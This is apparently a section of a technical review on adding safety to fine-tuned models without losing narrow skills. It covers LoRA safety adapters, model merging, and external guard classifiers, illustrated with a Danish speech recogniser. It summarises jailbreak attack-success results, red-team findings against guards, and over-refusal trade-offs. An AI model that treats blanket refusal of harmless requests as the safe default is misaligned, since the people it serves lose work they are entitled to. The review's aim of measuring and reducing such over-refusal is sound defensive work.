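Results are more favourable for larger chat models than for Qwen2-1.5B. In *Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace*, Mou, Zhou and colleagues (October 2025) trained three chat models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on 4,000 jailbreak prompts paired with safe answers. They compared a LoRA with full training, and also tried full training with 12,000 general examples mixed in. The table shows two of the models, with attack success measured on WildJailbreak.

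| Model and training | Attack success | MMLU | MATH-500 | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, original | 40.1 | 70.4 | 71.2 | 80.9 |
| Full, safety data only | 0.1 | 67.2 | 60.4 | 79.7 |
| Full, mixed data | 16.3 | 68.8 | 61.4 | 79.9 |
| LoRA, safety data only | 7.8 | 69.5 | 70.2 | 81.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, original | 18.3 | 54.5 | 45.8 | 68.6 |
| Full, safety data only | 0.1 | 9.3 | 32.6 | 66.3 |
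| Full, mixed data | 15.3 | 63.4 | 42.0 | 64.6 |
| LoRA, safety data only | 0.5 | 53.5 | 45.6 | 68.4 |

With LoRA, two models lost at most about 1 point on any of these ability tests, and both were safer than with mixed data. The third model, Mistral-7B, lost more, falling from 56.8 to 53.4 on MMLU. Using DPO with LoRA also preserved most abilities but left the models much less safe than supervised training did, and 29.4% of attacks on Qwen still succeeded.

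Llama scored 9.3 on MMLU after full training. Guessing would score about 25 because the questions have four options, so lost knowledge alone can't explain the result. Mou and colleagues read some of the replies and found that the model often refused harmless questions. Their comparison doesn't include over-refusal rates, so it is unclear how often the LoRA versions refused harmless requests that sound dangerous.

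They also tested safety adapters as a series of patches. They split 15 kinds of jailbreak into three groups and trained on one group at a time. Attack success on Qwen fell from 40.1% to 32.6%, then 21.7%, then 14.6%, while its MATH-500 score fell by 1 point overall. This approach suits developers who keep discovering new attacks and don't want to rebalance a large training mixture each time.

Mou and colleagues attribute these results to orthogonality between the LoRA update and the original weights. As in null-space projection, a LoRA that acts only on input directions with little effect on the original matrix's output should barely change the output for ordinary inputs. They compared the eight main input directions of each update with those of the original matrix, on a scale where 0 means orthogonal and 1 means identical. In the matrices with the most overlap, the largest value was typically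 below 0.1 for LoRA and above 0.4 for full training.

Those numbers are weaker evidence than they look, because random directions in a large space are nearly orthogonal. Random updates would give a largest overlap of roughly 0.06 across all the matrices of an 8-billion-parameter model, so a value below 0.1 doesn't show that the LoRA confines safety to a special set of directions. Eight directions are also a small share of those a matrix responds to, and a narrow skill may depend on the others.

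A more direct measurement supports their conclusion better. On harmless instructions, LoRA changed the model's internal activity less than full training did, and on jailbreaks it changed the activity more. LoRA's weight changes were larger than full training's in most layers, so small updates can't be the whole reason it spared other abilities. Mou and colleagues also found that rank had only a slight effect. Very small ranks reduced ability somewhat more, the opposite of what Xue and Mirzasoleiman's theorem predicts.

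Their last comparison, the most relevant to specialised models, used LoRAs trained on finance and on code, with 4,000 examples each. These LoRAs reduced general ability more than the safety LoRA did and overlapped more with the original model's main directions. A skill adapter may therefore be more entangled with the original model than a safety adapter is, and more sensitive to changes elsewhere in the model.

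### A reusable safety adapter

Wang, Kou and colleagues (2026), in *SafeGene*, tested a separate safety adapter on models that already had a narrow skill. They published the method in June 2026. It builds the adapter once for each family of models with the same architecture:

1. Take a safe model and make a copy with weakened safety.
2. Attach a LoRA to every layer of the weakened copy, and train it to imitate the safe model on harmful requests while still answering harmless ones normally.
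3. Rank the layers by how much more active they are on harmful inputs than on harmless ones. Keep the LoRA only in the highest-ranked layers (70% of them in the main tests on Qwen2.5-7B).
4. Attach this adapter to a model fine-tuned for some task, and use a small set of examples to adjust one number per layer, which sets the adapter's strength there.

In a layer with both kinds of adapter, the final weights are

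W + ΔW_task + α·ΔW_safety

where α is the adjustable strength. It starts at 1, and the two updates themselves stay frozen.

Wang, Kou and colleagues tested five models of 1.5 to 9 billion parameters on four tasks: news topics, sentiment, logical inference and yes/no questions. Fine-tuning for the tasks had raised the average attack success rate from 32.2% to 39.9%, and the safety LoRA adapter lowered it to 28.4%. Average task accuracy was 90.06% before the adapter and 90.12% after it. The rise came from one result, a 5.9-point gain on news topics in GLM-4-9B. Excluding that result, accuracy fell by an average of about 0.25 points, and the largest single loss was 1.2 points.

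The adapter preserved the skills very well, but the models still gave harmful answers to more than a quarter of harmful requests. That figure depends heavily on the judge. Before the adapter was attached, the main judge counted about 43% of attacks on the fine-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-7B as successful, while a second judge, a larger language model, counted 3% (80 of 2,400). Both judges counted fewer successful attacks with the adapter, and the second judge's count fell to 11.

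Adjusting the strengths (α) made little difference. With every α fixed at 1, accuracy on Qwen2.5-7B was 0.1 to 0.9 points lower and attack success was 1.0 to 1.6 points higher. The adapter could therefore work almost unchanged on a new task.

This is encouraging for narrow skills, since sorting news into topics is a very narrow one. But each answer is only a label, and a model can still choose the right label despite small disturbances that would cause errors in a transcript. The tests also covered only text, and Wang, Kou and colleagues leave over-refusal to later work.

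### What happens when two adapters are active together

Storing two adapters separately does not stop them from affecting each other. Within one layer, their effects on the output simply add up. But that output is the next layer's input. Call the skill adapter's updates in two successive layers K₁ and K₂, and the safety adapter's S₁ and S₂. Even if we leave out everything nonlinear, the two layers together compute

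(W₂ + K₂ + S₂)(W₁ + K₁ + S₁)x

Multiplying this out gives the terms K₂S₁x and S₂K₁x, which are absent when either adapter runs alone. In K₂S₁x, the skill adapter in the second layer acts on a change that the safety adapter made in the first. If the developers trained the two adapters separately, training didn't adjust either one to these terms. Making the adapters orthogonal within each layer doesn't remove the terms, and the nonlinear parts of a real model add further interactions.

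Zhu, Li and Cai (2026), in *When Do Task Vectors Interfere?*, measured the size of such interactions. They trained adapters for several tasks on Qwen2.5 models and on Llama 3.1 8B. If two adapters don't interact, the logits with both active should be

logits(code) + logits(safety) − logits(neither)

They measured how far the model's actual probabilities for the first token were from this prediction, then divided that by how far the two adapters together had moved the probabilities from the original model's. The ratio is zero when the effects add up exactly. With a 1.5-billion-parameter model and code prompts, it was 2.5% for a code adapter combined with a mathematics adapter, 8.5% with a safety adapter, and about 0.4% with a random change of the same size.

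The difference between the two pairs depended on the prompt. The next table shows, in percentage points, how much higher the ratio was for code and safety than for code and mathematics.

| Prompts | Difference |
|---|---|
| Mathematics, plain | 0.4 |
| Code, plain | 6.9 |
| Code, in the template used to train the adapters | 0.3 |
| Code, in an unfamiliar chat template | 12.5 |

The difference was almost invisible when prompts used the training template. Zhu and colleagues say this is because the familiar format makes each adapter's own effect much larger, so the interaction is a smaller share of the total. A test that uses only the training template can miss interactions that appear when users phrase things differently.

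An interaction isn't necessarily harmful. Zhu and colleagues tested whether the combined models wrote working programs, and the results were consistent with anything from no extra damage by the safety adapter to moderate damage. The difference between the pairs was larger in the 7-billion-parameter model than in the 1.5-billion one for both code and general instructions, so larger models don't seem to avoid the problem.

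Attempts to predict bad combinations from the adapters' weights have not worked well. Zhu and colleagues found that simple summaries of the weights did not predict which pairs would interact. In *PermDoRA*, Sivaramakrishnan, Kombaiah Seetha and colleagues (2026) combined adapters for different subjects and found that the angle between them only weakly predicted performance. However, the combined models answered only about 0.5% to 1.2% of the test questions correctly, so any difference would have been hard to detect. In *Rethinking Inter-LoRA Orthogonality in Adapter Merging*, Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2025) forced image-generation adapters for objects and styles to be strictly orthogonal, but their meanings still did not separate cleanly.

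Other evidence suggests that serious conflicts are uncommon. *LoRA on the Go* (2025) combines the outputs of up to 20 adapters chosen separately for each input. About 16% of the chosen pairs pushed the model's activity in partly opposite directions, yet performance stayed stable. But those adapters were chosen to suit the input, whereas a safety adapter has to run on every request, including ordinary dictation.

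For the Danish recogniser, the safest arrangement is probably to load the speech LoRA, freeze it, and train a rank-1 safety adapter on top, so that the safety adapter learns with the speech LoRA's effects already present. This alone doesn't protect transcription, because training on refusal data doesn't penalise bad transcripts. The developers could add replayed clips to the training, or use the null-space projection described earlier to stop the safety adapter from responding to ordinary speech. They should then compare word error rates with the safety adapter on and off, using instructions worded differently from those in training.

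## Can merging separately trained models combine skill and safety?

Model merging combines the weights of trained models by arithmetic, without further training. Running a skill adapter and a safety adapter together is a simple form of merging, because it adds both updates to the same weights. Some merged models combine skill and safety very well, but a poor mixture can lose much of both.

### Averaging models and adding changes

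Interpolation takes a weighted average of two models:

θ_merged = (1 − λ)θ_A + λθ_B

Here θ_A and θ_B are the complete lists of weights, and the mixing weight λ runs from 0 (all A) to 1 (all B).

Task arithmetic works with changes to the weights. Subtracting an original model's weights from those of a fine-tuned version gives a task vector, τ, which records everything that fine-tuning changed. Developers can add several task vectors to the original model:

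θ_merged = θ_original + a·τ_skill + b·τ_safety

The numbers a and b set the strength of each update. Averaging two models trained from the same original is the special case where a and b add up to 1, so it always shrinks both updates.

Suppose a model has two weights. If the skill update is (2, 0) and the safety update is (0, 2), their sum, (2, 2), contains both updates in full, while an equal average, (1, 1), contains half of each. If the skill update is instead (2, 1) and the safety update is (−2, 1), the sum is (0, 2), and the two changes to the first weight cancel. No choice of a and b can preserve both changes, because the skill depends on raising that weight and safety depends on lowering it.

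For a LoRA, interpolating between the original and fine-tuned models only scales the update: (1 − λ)W + λ(W + BA) = W + λBA. Developers can therefore try different mixtures by changing λ. To merge two LoRAs, they should add the products B₁A₁ and B₂A₂. Adding the small matrices first would give (B₁ + B₂)(A₁ + A₂), which also includes B₁A₂ and B₂A₁, terms that neither LoRA learned.

### What merging needs

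Averaging two models' weights only makes sense if each weight has the same role in both models. Two networks that start from different random weights can learn the same features but store them in a different order, so averaging them mixes weights for unrelated features. Models fine-tuned from a common ancestor usually keep its order. Merging therefore requires matching architectures and, in practice, a shared ancestor.

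The Danish recogniser's backbone is Qwen2.5-3B, so its safety update would have to come from another version of Qwen2.5-3B, not from Llama or the 7-billion-parameter Qwen. The audio encoder and the projector have no counterpart in a text model, so the developers would leave them unchanged.

Merging is attractive when data is scarce because it needs no new training data. A safety update could come from a model that someone else trained on text. But choosing the mixing weight still requires a validation set in the right medium. For the Danish model, that means held-out clips, spoken harmful requests and harmless speech that sounds dangerous. Testing can also take longer than training. Lee and colleagues needed about an hour to safety-tune a vision model and about 90 minutes to test its visual ability once. At that rate, testing nine mixing weights would take 13.5 hours.

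*Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF* (2023) applied an early form of merging to reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's preferences between answers. This training damaged OpenLLaMA-3B's older language abilities. Averaging the weights from before and after training gave a better trade-off between alignment and those abilities than a wide range of competing methods. The best mixture differed between layers, and several later methods treat layers separately for this reason.

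### A merged vision model

Lee and colleagues used merging to protect visual skill. Their sequentially trained model was safe but had lost much of its score on images, so they merged it with a version of the same vision model that they had trained further on conversations about images. They gave the safe model a weight of 0.4 and the conversational model a weight of 0.6.

| Model | Attack success, text | Attack success, images | Accuracy on images | Harmless XSTest prompts refused |
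|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2, sequential | 0.7% | 0.7% | 42.3 | 73.2% |
| LLaMA-2, merged | 0.3% | 0.7% | 61.6 | – |
| Vicuna, conversational | 57.6% | 93.1% | 61.9 | 24.7% |
| Vicuna, sequential | 1.0% | 1.1% | 39.9 | 92.8% |
| Vicuna, merged | 0.8% | 1.1% | 49.4 | 31.1% |

The merged LLaMA-2 model was as safe as its safe parent, and its average accuracy was 61.6, compared with 64.3 before safety tuning. Most of the original drop had come from MME, the yes/no test, and the average could not have reached 61.6 unless most of the MME score returned. Merging therefore seems to have restored an answer format or removed refusals more than it recovered lost visual ability.

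In the Vicuna version, merging removed nearly all the added refusals of harmless prompts, but accuracy stayed 12.5 points below that of the conversational parent. This looks like a partial success, though Lee and colleagues describe it as balanced performance that supports merging regardless of the backbone. They appear to have chosen the 0.4 weight using the same benchmarks on which they report results, and their selection score left out refusals of harmless prompts.

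In both versions, the merged model still refused when the safe model contributed less than half of the mixture. Refusal may need only a fraction of the safety update. If so, the model trained for a skill could make up most of the mixture.

Two more elaborate merging methods, TIES and DARE, gave slightly lower accuracy and slightly higher attack success than plain averaging on the LLaMA-2 models. TIES keeps only the largest weight changes and resolves conflicts over whether a weight should increase or decrease. DARE drops weight changes at random and enlarges the rest.

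### Going part of the way back to the original

When fine-tuning for a skill has weakened a model's safety, merging it with the original model can restore it. In *Safeguard Fine-Tuned LLMs Through Pre- and Post-Tuning Model Merging*, Farn, Su and colleagues (2024) averaged the weights of each fine-tuned model with those of the chat model it came from. They trained with LoRAs, so this amounts to scaling down the LoRA's changes to the weights. The table shows their results for Llama 3 8B, with attack success measured on AdvBench. The medical and tool-use scores measure similarity to reference answers.

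| Skill | Skill score, fine-tuned | Skill score, merged | Attack success, fine-tuned | Attack success, merged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | 67.8 | 69.2 | 4.3% | 0.6% |
| Medical advice | 57.1 | 57.4 | 30.1% | 0.3% |
| Code | 74.2 | 75.3 | 2.3% | 0.7% |
| Tool use | 89.9 | 92.7 | 0.8% | 0.8% |

Merging kept or improved all four skills, possibly because full-strength fine-tuning had overfitted. The medical result is the only large gain in safety. On Gemma 2 2B and Qwen2.5-7B, attacks succeeded less than 3% of the time after fine-tuning, so there was little safety to restore.

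Farn and colleagues chose λ by testing only for skill. On the medical task, DARE and another merging method, SLERP, scored slightly higher on skill than plain averaging. But attacks from a second set, HEx-PHI, succeeded 23% to 24% of the time against the DARE and SLERP models, compared with 4% for plain averaging. Selecting for skill alone can therefore produce an unsafe mixture that is only marginally more skilled.

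The Danish developers would instead average their recogniser with its safety-tuned version. A similar merged baseline in the OGPSA study kept other abilities but lost some safety.

### Merging only some layers

Djuhera, Kadhe and colleagues (2025), in *SafeMERGE*, also tried to restore safety after fine-tuning, but changed only the layers that seemed to have lost it. Their safe model was a separate LoRA trained on 100 to 2,500 safety examples. The method has four steps.

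1. For each layer, subtract the weights of the unaligned base model from those of the chat model. Call the difference V.
2. Take the skill LoRA's update to that layer, U, and compute VVᵀU, which keeps mainly the part of U that lies along directions alignment changed.
3. Compute the cosine between U and VVᵀU. A low value means that the skill update lies mostly outside those directions.
4. If the cosine is below a threshold, usually 0.6 to 0.8, replace U with αU + (1 − α)U_safe, where U_safe is the safety LoRA's update. Otherwise leave U alone.

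V contains everything the chat model learned after pretraining, so it is only a rough guide to safety. It still worked much better than selecting layers by the size of their changes. With that simpler rule, Llama 3.1 scored 42.1% on school mathematics (GSM8K), down from 73.8% before any fine-tuning.

The next table compares SafeMERGE with two alternatives: averaging every layer with the chat model, and adding safety examples to the fine-tuning data. Each cell gives task accuracy, then the share of harmful answers on the DirectHarm set, both in per cent.

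| Model and task | Fine-tuned | All layers averaged | Safety data added | SafeMERGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, PubMedQA | 72.6 / 12.5 | 64.5 / 8.1 | 71.2 / 12.2 | 72.2 / 8.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, GSM8K | 78.2 / 28.3 | 77.1 / 13.5 | 77.4 / 12.5 | 78.5 / 8.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, GSM8K | 77.0 / 22.1 | 65.7 / 17.7 | 77.8 / 12.5 | 78.4 / 10.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, PubMedQA | 78.8 / 20.2 | 77.6 / 14.9 | 79.2 / 13.1 | 79.5 / 11.1 |

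On Llama 2, SafeMERGE was exactly as safe as averaging every layer and nearly 8 points more accurate on PubMedQA, a set of biomedical questions. Its lead over adding safety data to the fine-tuning set was small in most cases, so developers who have not yet fine-tuned their model may find that simpler method good enough.

Some of the skill gained from fine-tuning may be formatting. Djuhera and colleagues scored GSM8K by exact match, and Qwen2.5-7B got 54.6% before fine-tuning. Niu and colleagues had measured about 82% for a Qwen2.5 model of that size, and Cai and colleagues about 91%. Fine-tuning probably taught the model how to present answers as much as how to solve problems, and averaging every layer then undid some of what it had learned about presentation.

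### Transplanting safety into medical models

In *The Forgotten Shield*, Zhao, Mou and colleagues (2026) worked with medical models that read both text and images. Medical training had made one of these models, Lingshu-7B, less safe than its base model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B. The researchers wanted to restore safety without losing medical accuracy.

Zhao and colleagues derived a safety vector from the base model by making a deliberately unsafe copy and subtracting the copy's weights from the base model's. They got the medical vector by subtracting the base model's weights from Lingshu's. They then removed the part of the safety vector that lies along the medical vector, as OGPSA does with gradients. In the earlier example of cancelling updates, where the skill update is (2, 1), this changes the safety update from (−2, 1) to (−0.8, 1.6), which no longer opposes the skill update overall, although it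 still lowers the first weight. Finally, they scaled both vectors to length 1 and searched automatically for the best strength for each, scoring each candidate model on validation sets for safety and medicine.

The table shows Lingshu's averages across 15 safety tests and 8 medical tests. The last column is VQA-RAD, a set of questions about radiology images and the only medical test that uses pictures. RESTA is an earlier method that adds a safety vector without this search.

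| Lingshu-7B | Safe answers | Medical accuracy | VQA-RAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 53.1 | 61.6 | 67.4 |
| Averaged with its base model | 57.9 | 59.1 | 62.5 |
| RESTA | 98.2 | 48.0 | 61.4 |
| Random strengths, average of three | 86.3 | 51.0 | 59.9 |
| Search, one strength per vector | 90.4 | 60.6 | 66.3 |
| Search, separate strengths for each layer | 98.0 | 59.2 | 58.1 |

The simple search, which had to find only two strengths, gave the best balance. Using separate strengths for each layer made the model safer, but its accuracy on images fell by 9 points. Zhao and colleagues recommend the layer-by-layer version for medicine because safety matters most there, but a hospital that uses the model to read scans might reasonably put accuracy first.

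The danger that plain averaging poses to a narrow skill is clearest in their other model, HuatuoGPT-Vision-7B. Averaging it with its base model improved all seven text tests but lowered its VQA-RAD score from 65.2% to 55.7%. The base model evidently contributed general knowledge, but it diluted the image skills gained from medical training. The average score across all eight tests would rise, hiding this loss.

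### Skill and safety over a series of tasks

*Harmonious Parameter Adaptation in Continual Visual Instruction Tuning for Safety-Aligned MLLMs* (Wang, Che and colleagues, 2025; presented at CVPR 2026) tested a harder case. The researchers safety-tuned LLaVA-1.5-7B and then trained it on six visual tasks in turn, including driving scenes, image captions and finance charts. Each new task could weaken both the model's original safety and its skill at earlier tasks. At each stage, the safety came from the model as it was just before training on the new task.

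The HPA method selects columns of each weight matrix instead of averaging them. After the model is trained on a task, HPA uses 8 safety examples and 128 task examples to estimate how much each changed column matters to safety and to the task. It restores some columns to their old values, from 15% in the earliest layers down to 5% in the last, favouring columns that matter more to safety. For the other columns, it removes the part of the update that runs parallel to the layer's old weights.

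| After all six tasks | Average task score | Average loss on earlier tasks | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain training | 65.7 | 25.6 | 42.6% |
| EWC | 65.9 | 24.9 | 42.4% |
| Replay | 69.3 | 21.4 | 31.1% |
| Safe Delta | 73.3 | 6.9 | 5.0% |
| HPA | 75.7 | 4.9 | 4.8% |

Attack success was 2.9% before the six tasks, so HPA preserved nearly all of the model's safety. Safe Delta, an earlier method for keeping safety during fine-tuning, did almost as well until Wang, Che and colleagues made 0.1% of the training data harmful. Attack success then rose to 24.3% with Safe Delta but only 7.2% with HPA.

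The small loss on earlier tasks is less impressive than it looks, because it counts only what the model forgot after learning each task. The published scores imply that HPA initially learned the first five tasks about 8 points less well than plain training did. Accuracy on ImageNet, a test of naming objects, ended at 60.5%, compared with 94.0% for a model trained on that task alone. In one of two other task orders, plain training finished with a higher average task score than HPA (85.2 against 79.5), but it was far less safe.

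HPA needs little safety data. According to the paper's supplement, in the version with some harmful training data, doubling the safety set from 8 to 16 examples lowered attack success from 7.2% to 5.9%, while the average task score fell by 1.8 points. Larger sets did not improve safety further. The safe answers came from the safety-tuned model, so developers would only have to find a few harmful images and write requests to go with them.

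### When averaging weakens both

Choudhary, Fonseca and colleagues (2026), in *Asymmetric Collapse in Model Merging*, merged a version of the 1-billion-parameter Gemma 3 that sorted medical prompts into four levels of harm with each of two versions that refused jailbreaks. Merging put the sorting skill at risk. One refusal model was trained on about 262,000 examples and the other on about 9,000.

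| Model | Harm levels correct | Jailbreaks refused |
|---|---|---|
| Sorting model | 77.0% | 0.8% |
| Refusal model, 262,000 examples | 0.8% | 88.0% |
| Equal average with that model | 12.7% | 81.1% |
| Refusal model, 9,000 examples | 0.4% | 77.0% |
| Equal average with that model | 10.5% | 58.8% |

With the smaller refusal model, averaging weakened both abilities. DARE combined with TIES left almost no sorting skill with the larger refusal model (0.8% accuracy). With the smaller one, sorting accuracy was 20.0%, but the merged model refused only 29.2% of jailbreaks. Guessing among the four harm levels would be right about 25% of the time, so the merged models must often have answered with something other than a harm level, such as a refusal.

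The two updates were almost perpendicular, with a cosine of 0.011, so they did not cancel in the way the numerical example describes. Choudhary and colleagues attribute the loss of the sorting skill to the difference in size, since the larger refusal model's update was 4 to 5 times as long as the sorting model's in every layer. This explanation makes sense for methods such as TIES that favour large changes. But a plain average halves every update, whatever its size, and the sorting skill still collapsed when the gap was smaller. Half of the sorting update may be too little to preserve the skill. Testing the sorting model at half strength, with no refusal update, would show whether it is.

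The Danish developers could run the same test on their speech LoRA in a few minutes. If word error rate rises sharply at half strength, they should keep the speech update at full strength instead of averaging, and add a small amount of the safety update, increasing it until refusals appear. *Merging the Knowledge of LLMs for Automatic Speech Recognition* (2026) cites speech research that already uses task vectors to make up for scarce recordings and to correct for training on synthetic speech. Those experiments concern recognition, and whether refusals transfer as well is untested.

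## When is an external guard better than retraining?

A guard is a separate classifier that checks requests or answers. It leaves the component's weights unchanged, so the component can't lose any of its abilities, whereas replay, projection, separate adapters and merging all try to limit the damage from changing the component. A guard is probably the better choice for a narrow component that gets few harmful requests and runs on its developers' own servers. However, it adds delay and computation, blocks some harmless requests by mistake, and gives the developers a second system to maintain.

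### What each kind of guard can miss

An input guard checks the request before the model answers. Blocking a request saves the computation needed to answer it, but the guard can't take the model's answer into account. An output guard checks the answer. It can catch harm that was hard to spot in the request, but some answers look harmless when read without the request. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that attackers exploited this weakness in Anthropic's earlier guards, which checked requests and answers separately. The newer guard checks each answer together with the request while the model is still writing. Human testers found 13 serious weaknesses in 695,000 queries to the older system and 2 in 226,000 queries to the newer one. The rate fell by about half, although two cases are too few to measure it well.

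A text guard can also protect a speech or image model if another model first transcribes the recording or captions the picture. This takes little extra work for the Danish developers, whose recogniser already produces transcripts. But the guard can check only what the transcript contains. *AudioGuard* (Kang, Fang and Li, 2026) lists harms that a transcript leaves out, such as gunfire, screams, the cloned voice of a public figure, or sexual content spoken in a child's voice. Captions have the same weakness, since one might describe the drugs and syringes in Hu and colleagues' example as objects on a table.

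Mistakes in the transcript also affect the guard. If the recogniser gets the Danish word for a weapon wrong, the guard will classify the wrong word. Kang and colleagues prepared their text guard for such mistakes by turning training text into speech and back, which added realistic errors. They trained it only on English, but it improved on its starting model in all 17 languages they tested, which is encouraging for languages with little safety data.

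Their full system adds a second classifier that scores the waveform itself for sounds and types of voice. Rules then combine the two sets of scores, for example:

block if score(child's voice) ≥ τ₁ and score(sexual content) ≥ τ₂

The developers choose the thresholds τ₁ and τ₂, and they can change a rule without retraining either classifier. On clips where the harm depends on the voice and the words together, the system identified both correctly 83% of the time, compared with 36% for Google's Gemini 3 as a judge. But Kang and colleagues built this test themselves and left out harmful clips that ordinary transcript moderation caught, so it doesn't show how often a transcript guard fails on everyday speech. Some of their figures also conflict, since on one set of clips the system supposedly got both labels right 89% of the time but the sound label right only 79% of the time.

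### Wrongly blocked requests, delay and computing

Anthropic has measured its guards on real traffic. Its first system, described in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 conversations. Cunningham and colleagues describe another system, which flagged 0.05% of traffic, and some of those flags may have been correct. Both guards screen for help with weapons of mass destruction, which few ordinary requests touch on. A guard that also covered fraud, violence and self-harm would probably block more harmless requests.

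The first system increased compute use by 23%. The newer one runs a check that needs very little compute on every exchange and sends only suspicious exchanges to a larger classifier. It adds one-fortieth of the compute that a single-stage version does. That version added about 50% more than the earlier guards, so the newer system's overhead should be around 1%.

In *VoiceSHIELD-Small*, Ranjan, Sharma and colleagues (2026) describe their company's guard against attacks on voice assistants, such as attempts to extract a password. The guard wrongly blocked 1 of 647 harmless clips (0.15%) and missed 7 of 300 harmful ones (2.3%). With only one error, the true rate of wrong blocks could be as high as about 0.9%. The harmless clips were also easy cases, with requests such as setting a timer, recorded in English by actors in a studio. The one harmless clip it blocked had a non-native accent and two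 people talking at once, and four of the seven missed clips had loud background noise, conditions that would be common in a Danish call centre.

The guard takes 90 to 120 milliseconds on a mid-range graphics card, while the usual method of transcribing first and then checking the text takes 250 to 320. It is faster because it adds a small network of about 130,000 weights to a frozen Whisper encoder and doesn't wait for the transcript. The Danish recogniser already runs a frozen Whisper encoder, so its developers could attach a similar network with almost no extra computation. However, the network uses the average of the encoder's vectors over the whole recording, so it could miss a short harmful phrase in a long dictation.

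Other guards vary widely in speed. *SafeVision* (2025) reports less than 100 milliseconds per image, while the two-part audio system from Kang and colleagues takes 1.4 seconds per clip, a noticeable pause in a conversation. A guard can also be large relative to the model it protects. *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety Moderator* (2026), a guard for text and images, uses a 4-billion-parameter model, chosen for its speed and because its pretraining covered more than 140 languages. Even that guard would be larger than the Danish recogniser's 3-billion-parameter backbone.

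A guard is easier to adjust than a retrained model, which needs another round of training to change the balance between missing harmful requests and refusing harmless ones. The guard scores each request, and developers set the threshold at which it blocks. When Ranjan and colleagues lowered the threshold to 0.1, their guard missed about 1.6% of harmful clips and blocked 0.45% of harmless ones. At 0.7, it missed 5.6% of harmful clips and blocked no harmless ones. These rates are approximate, since some don't correspond to a whole number of clips out of 300.

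### A worked example with 10,000 requests

Suppose 10,000 requests arrive and 1% of them are harmful. The developers can choose between a guard that blocks 90% of harmful requests and 1% of harmless ones, and a retrained model that refuses 98% of harmful requests and 10% of harmless ones. For simplicity, assume the unguarded model answers every request.

There are 100 harmful requests and 9,900 harmless ones. The guard lets through 10 harmful requests and blocks 99 harmless ones. The retrained model answers 2 harmful requests and refuses 990 harmless ones. Retraining therefore stops 8 more harmful requests and refuses 891 more harmless ones, or about 111 extra refusals for each extra harmful request it stops.

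| Harmful share | Harmful answered: guard | Harmful answered: retrained | Harmless refused: guard | Harmless refused: retrained | Extra refusals per extra harmful request stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1 | 0.2 | 100 | 999 | 1,124 |
| 1% | 10 | 2 | 99 | 990 | 111 |
| 10% | 100 | 20 | 90 | 900 | 10 |
| 50% | 500 | 100 | 50 | 500 | 1.1 |

The choice depends on how bad a harmful answer is. Let p be the harmful share, and let k be the number of wrong refusals that would do as much damage as one harmful answer. Retraining is better when

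k × 0.08p > 0.09(1 − p)

The 0.08 is the difference between 98% and 90%, and the 0.09 is the difference between 10% and 1%. If both errors matter equally (k = 1), retraining is better only when more than 53% of requests are harmful. That threshold falls to 1.1% if k is 100 and to 0.11% if k is 1,000. The guard looks better for Danish dictation, where a harmful answer would mostly be embarrassing. A model that could give useful help with a weapon might justify a k in the thousands, and retraining could then be worth the refusals even if harmful requests were rare.

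The example leaves out the safety tax, which counts against retraining. The retrained model may answer the 8,910 harmless requests it still accepts less well than before. In retraining's favor, the 10% over-refusal rate may be too high, because researchers usually measure over-refusal on prompts that sound dangerous, which are rare in ordinary traffic. Yang and colleagues' vector method kept it just above 2%. At 2%, the figure in the 1% row would fall from 111 extra refusals to about 12.

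Developers can also use a guard with a retrained model. If the two made their mistakes independently, only 0.2 of the 100 harmful requests would get an answer on average. But together they would refuse about 1,079 harmless requests, so adding a guard doesn't fix a model that refuses too much.

### Guards need data in the right medium

Training a guard also requires recordings and pictures, which are in short supply. *SingGuard* (2026) tested guards on images with no accompanying text, using F1, a score that is high only when a guard catches most harmful items and raises few false alarms. Meta's Llama Guard 3 Vision scored 0.0025 out of 1 on weapons and 0.19 on violence. The 4-billion-parameter version of SingGuard, whose training included a balanced set of images, averaged 0.91 across six test sets.

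That comparison is a little unfair, because Meta designed its guard for conversations about images and may not count a photograph of a gun as a violation. But *ProGuard* (2025) also finds that image guards' training data leans towards text. A developer who picks a guard because it accepts images should still test it on images.

The amount of data used to train a guard varies widely. Chen, Pinto and colleagues (2024) assembled 2 million videos to train and test the video guard in *SafeWatch*, while Ranjan and colleagues trained their guard on 4,416 clips, 1,400 of them harmful. Yang and colleagues safety-tuned a whole audio model with only 1,400 items, so a guard may need more recordings than retraining does. However, a badly trained guard can't make the recogniser's transcripts worse, and the developers can switch it off.

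### Guards can forget too

A guard is a fine-tuned model with one narrow skill, so updating it could damage that skill. Hossain, Puppala and colleagues tested this in *When Safety Geometry Collapses* (May 2026) by fine-tuning three guards on 2,000 harmless examples from Alpaca, a set of general instructions. Granite Guardian's refusal rate on harmful prompts fell from 85% to 0%, and WildGuard's fell from 35% to 5%. Llama Guard 3's rose from 5% to 15%.

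These figures are weak evidence that the guards stopped working. They come from 20 prompts, and software counted a response as a refusal only if it contained certain keywords. Guards normally output a label such as "unsafe", which the software missed, so Llama Guard 3 seemed to refuse almost nothing even before fine-tuning. Something could also have gone wrong in the Granite Guardian run, because several measures of how the model's internal activity separates harmful from harmless prompts fell to exactly zero after fewer than 200 small training steps.

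In a larger and more convincing test, WildGuard's attack success rate rose from 9.2% to 17.1% over four sets of harmful prompts, with Llama Guard 3 as the judge. But this rate seems to measure whether WildGuard wrote something harmful, when a guard's job is to label harmful requests correctly. Alpaca is also an odd choice of training data for a guard, because it teaches a classifier to chat.

Hossain and colleagues also tried penalizing changes to the internal activity that separates harmful prompts from harmless ones. With this penalty, Granite Guardian refused 75% of the prompts after fine-tuning, and WildGuard's attack success fell to 3.6%, lower than before any fine-tuning. The penalty used 80 example prompts, many of them repeats.

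Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026) showed in *UNIGUARD* that a guard can learn something new with hardly any forgetting. They started with a 0.6-billion-parameter guard that worked well on single prompts and answers but badly on unfamiliar formats, such as logs of what an AI agent had done. They wrote each of 1,000 safety cases in several formats, including longer conversations and agent logs, and trained the guard to treat all versions of a case alike. On three tests with unfamiliar formats or rules, its average F1 rose from 24 to 69 out of 100. On eight of the older kinds of test, its F1 fell by an average of 0.35 points, and the largest drop was 1.0.

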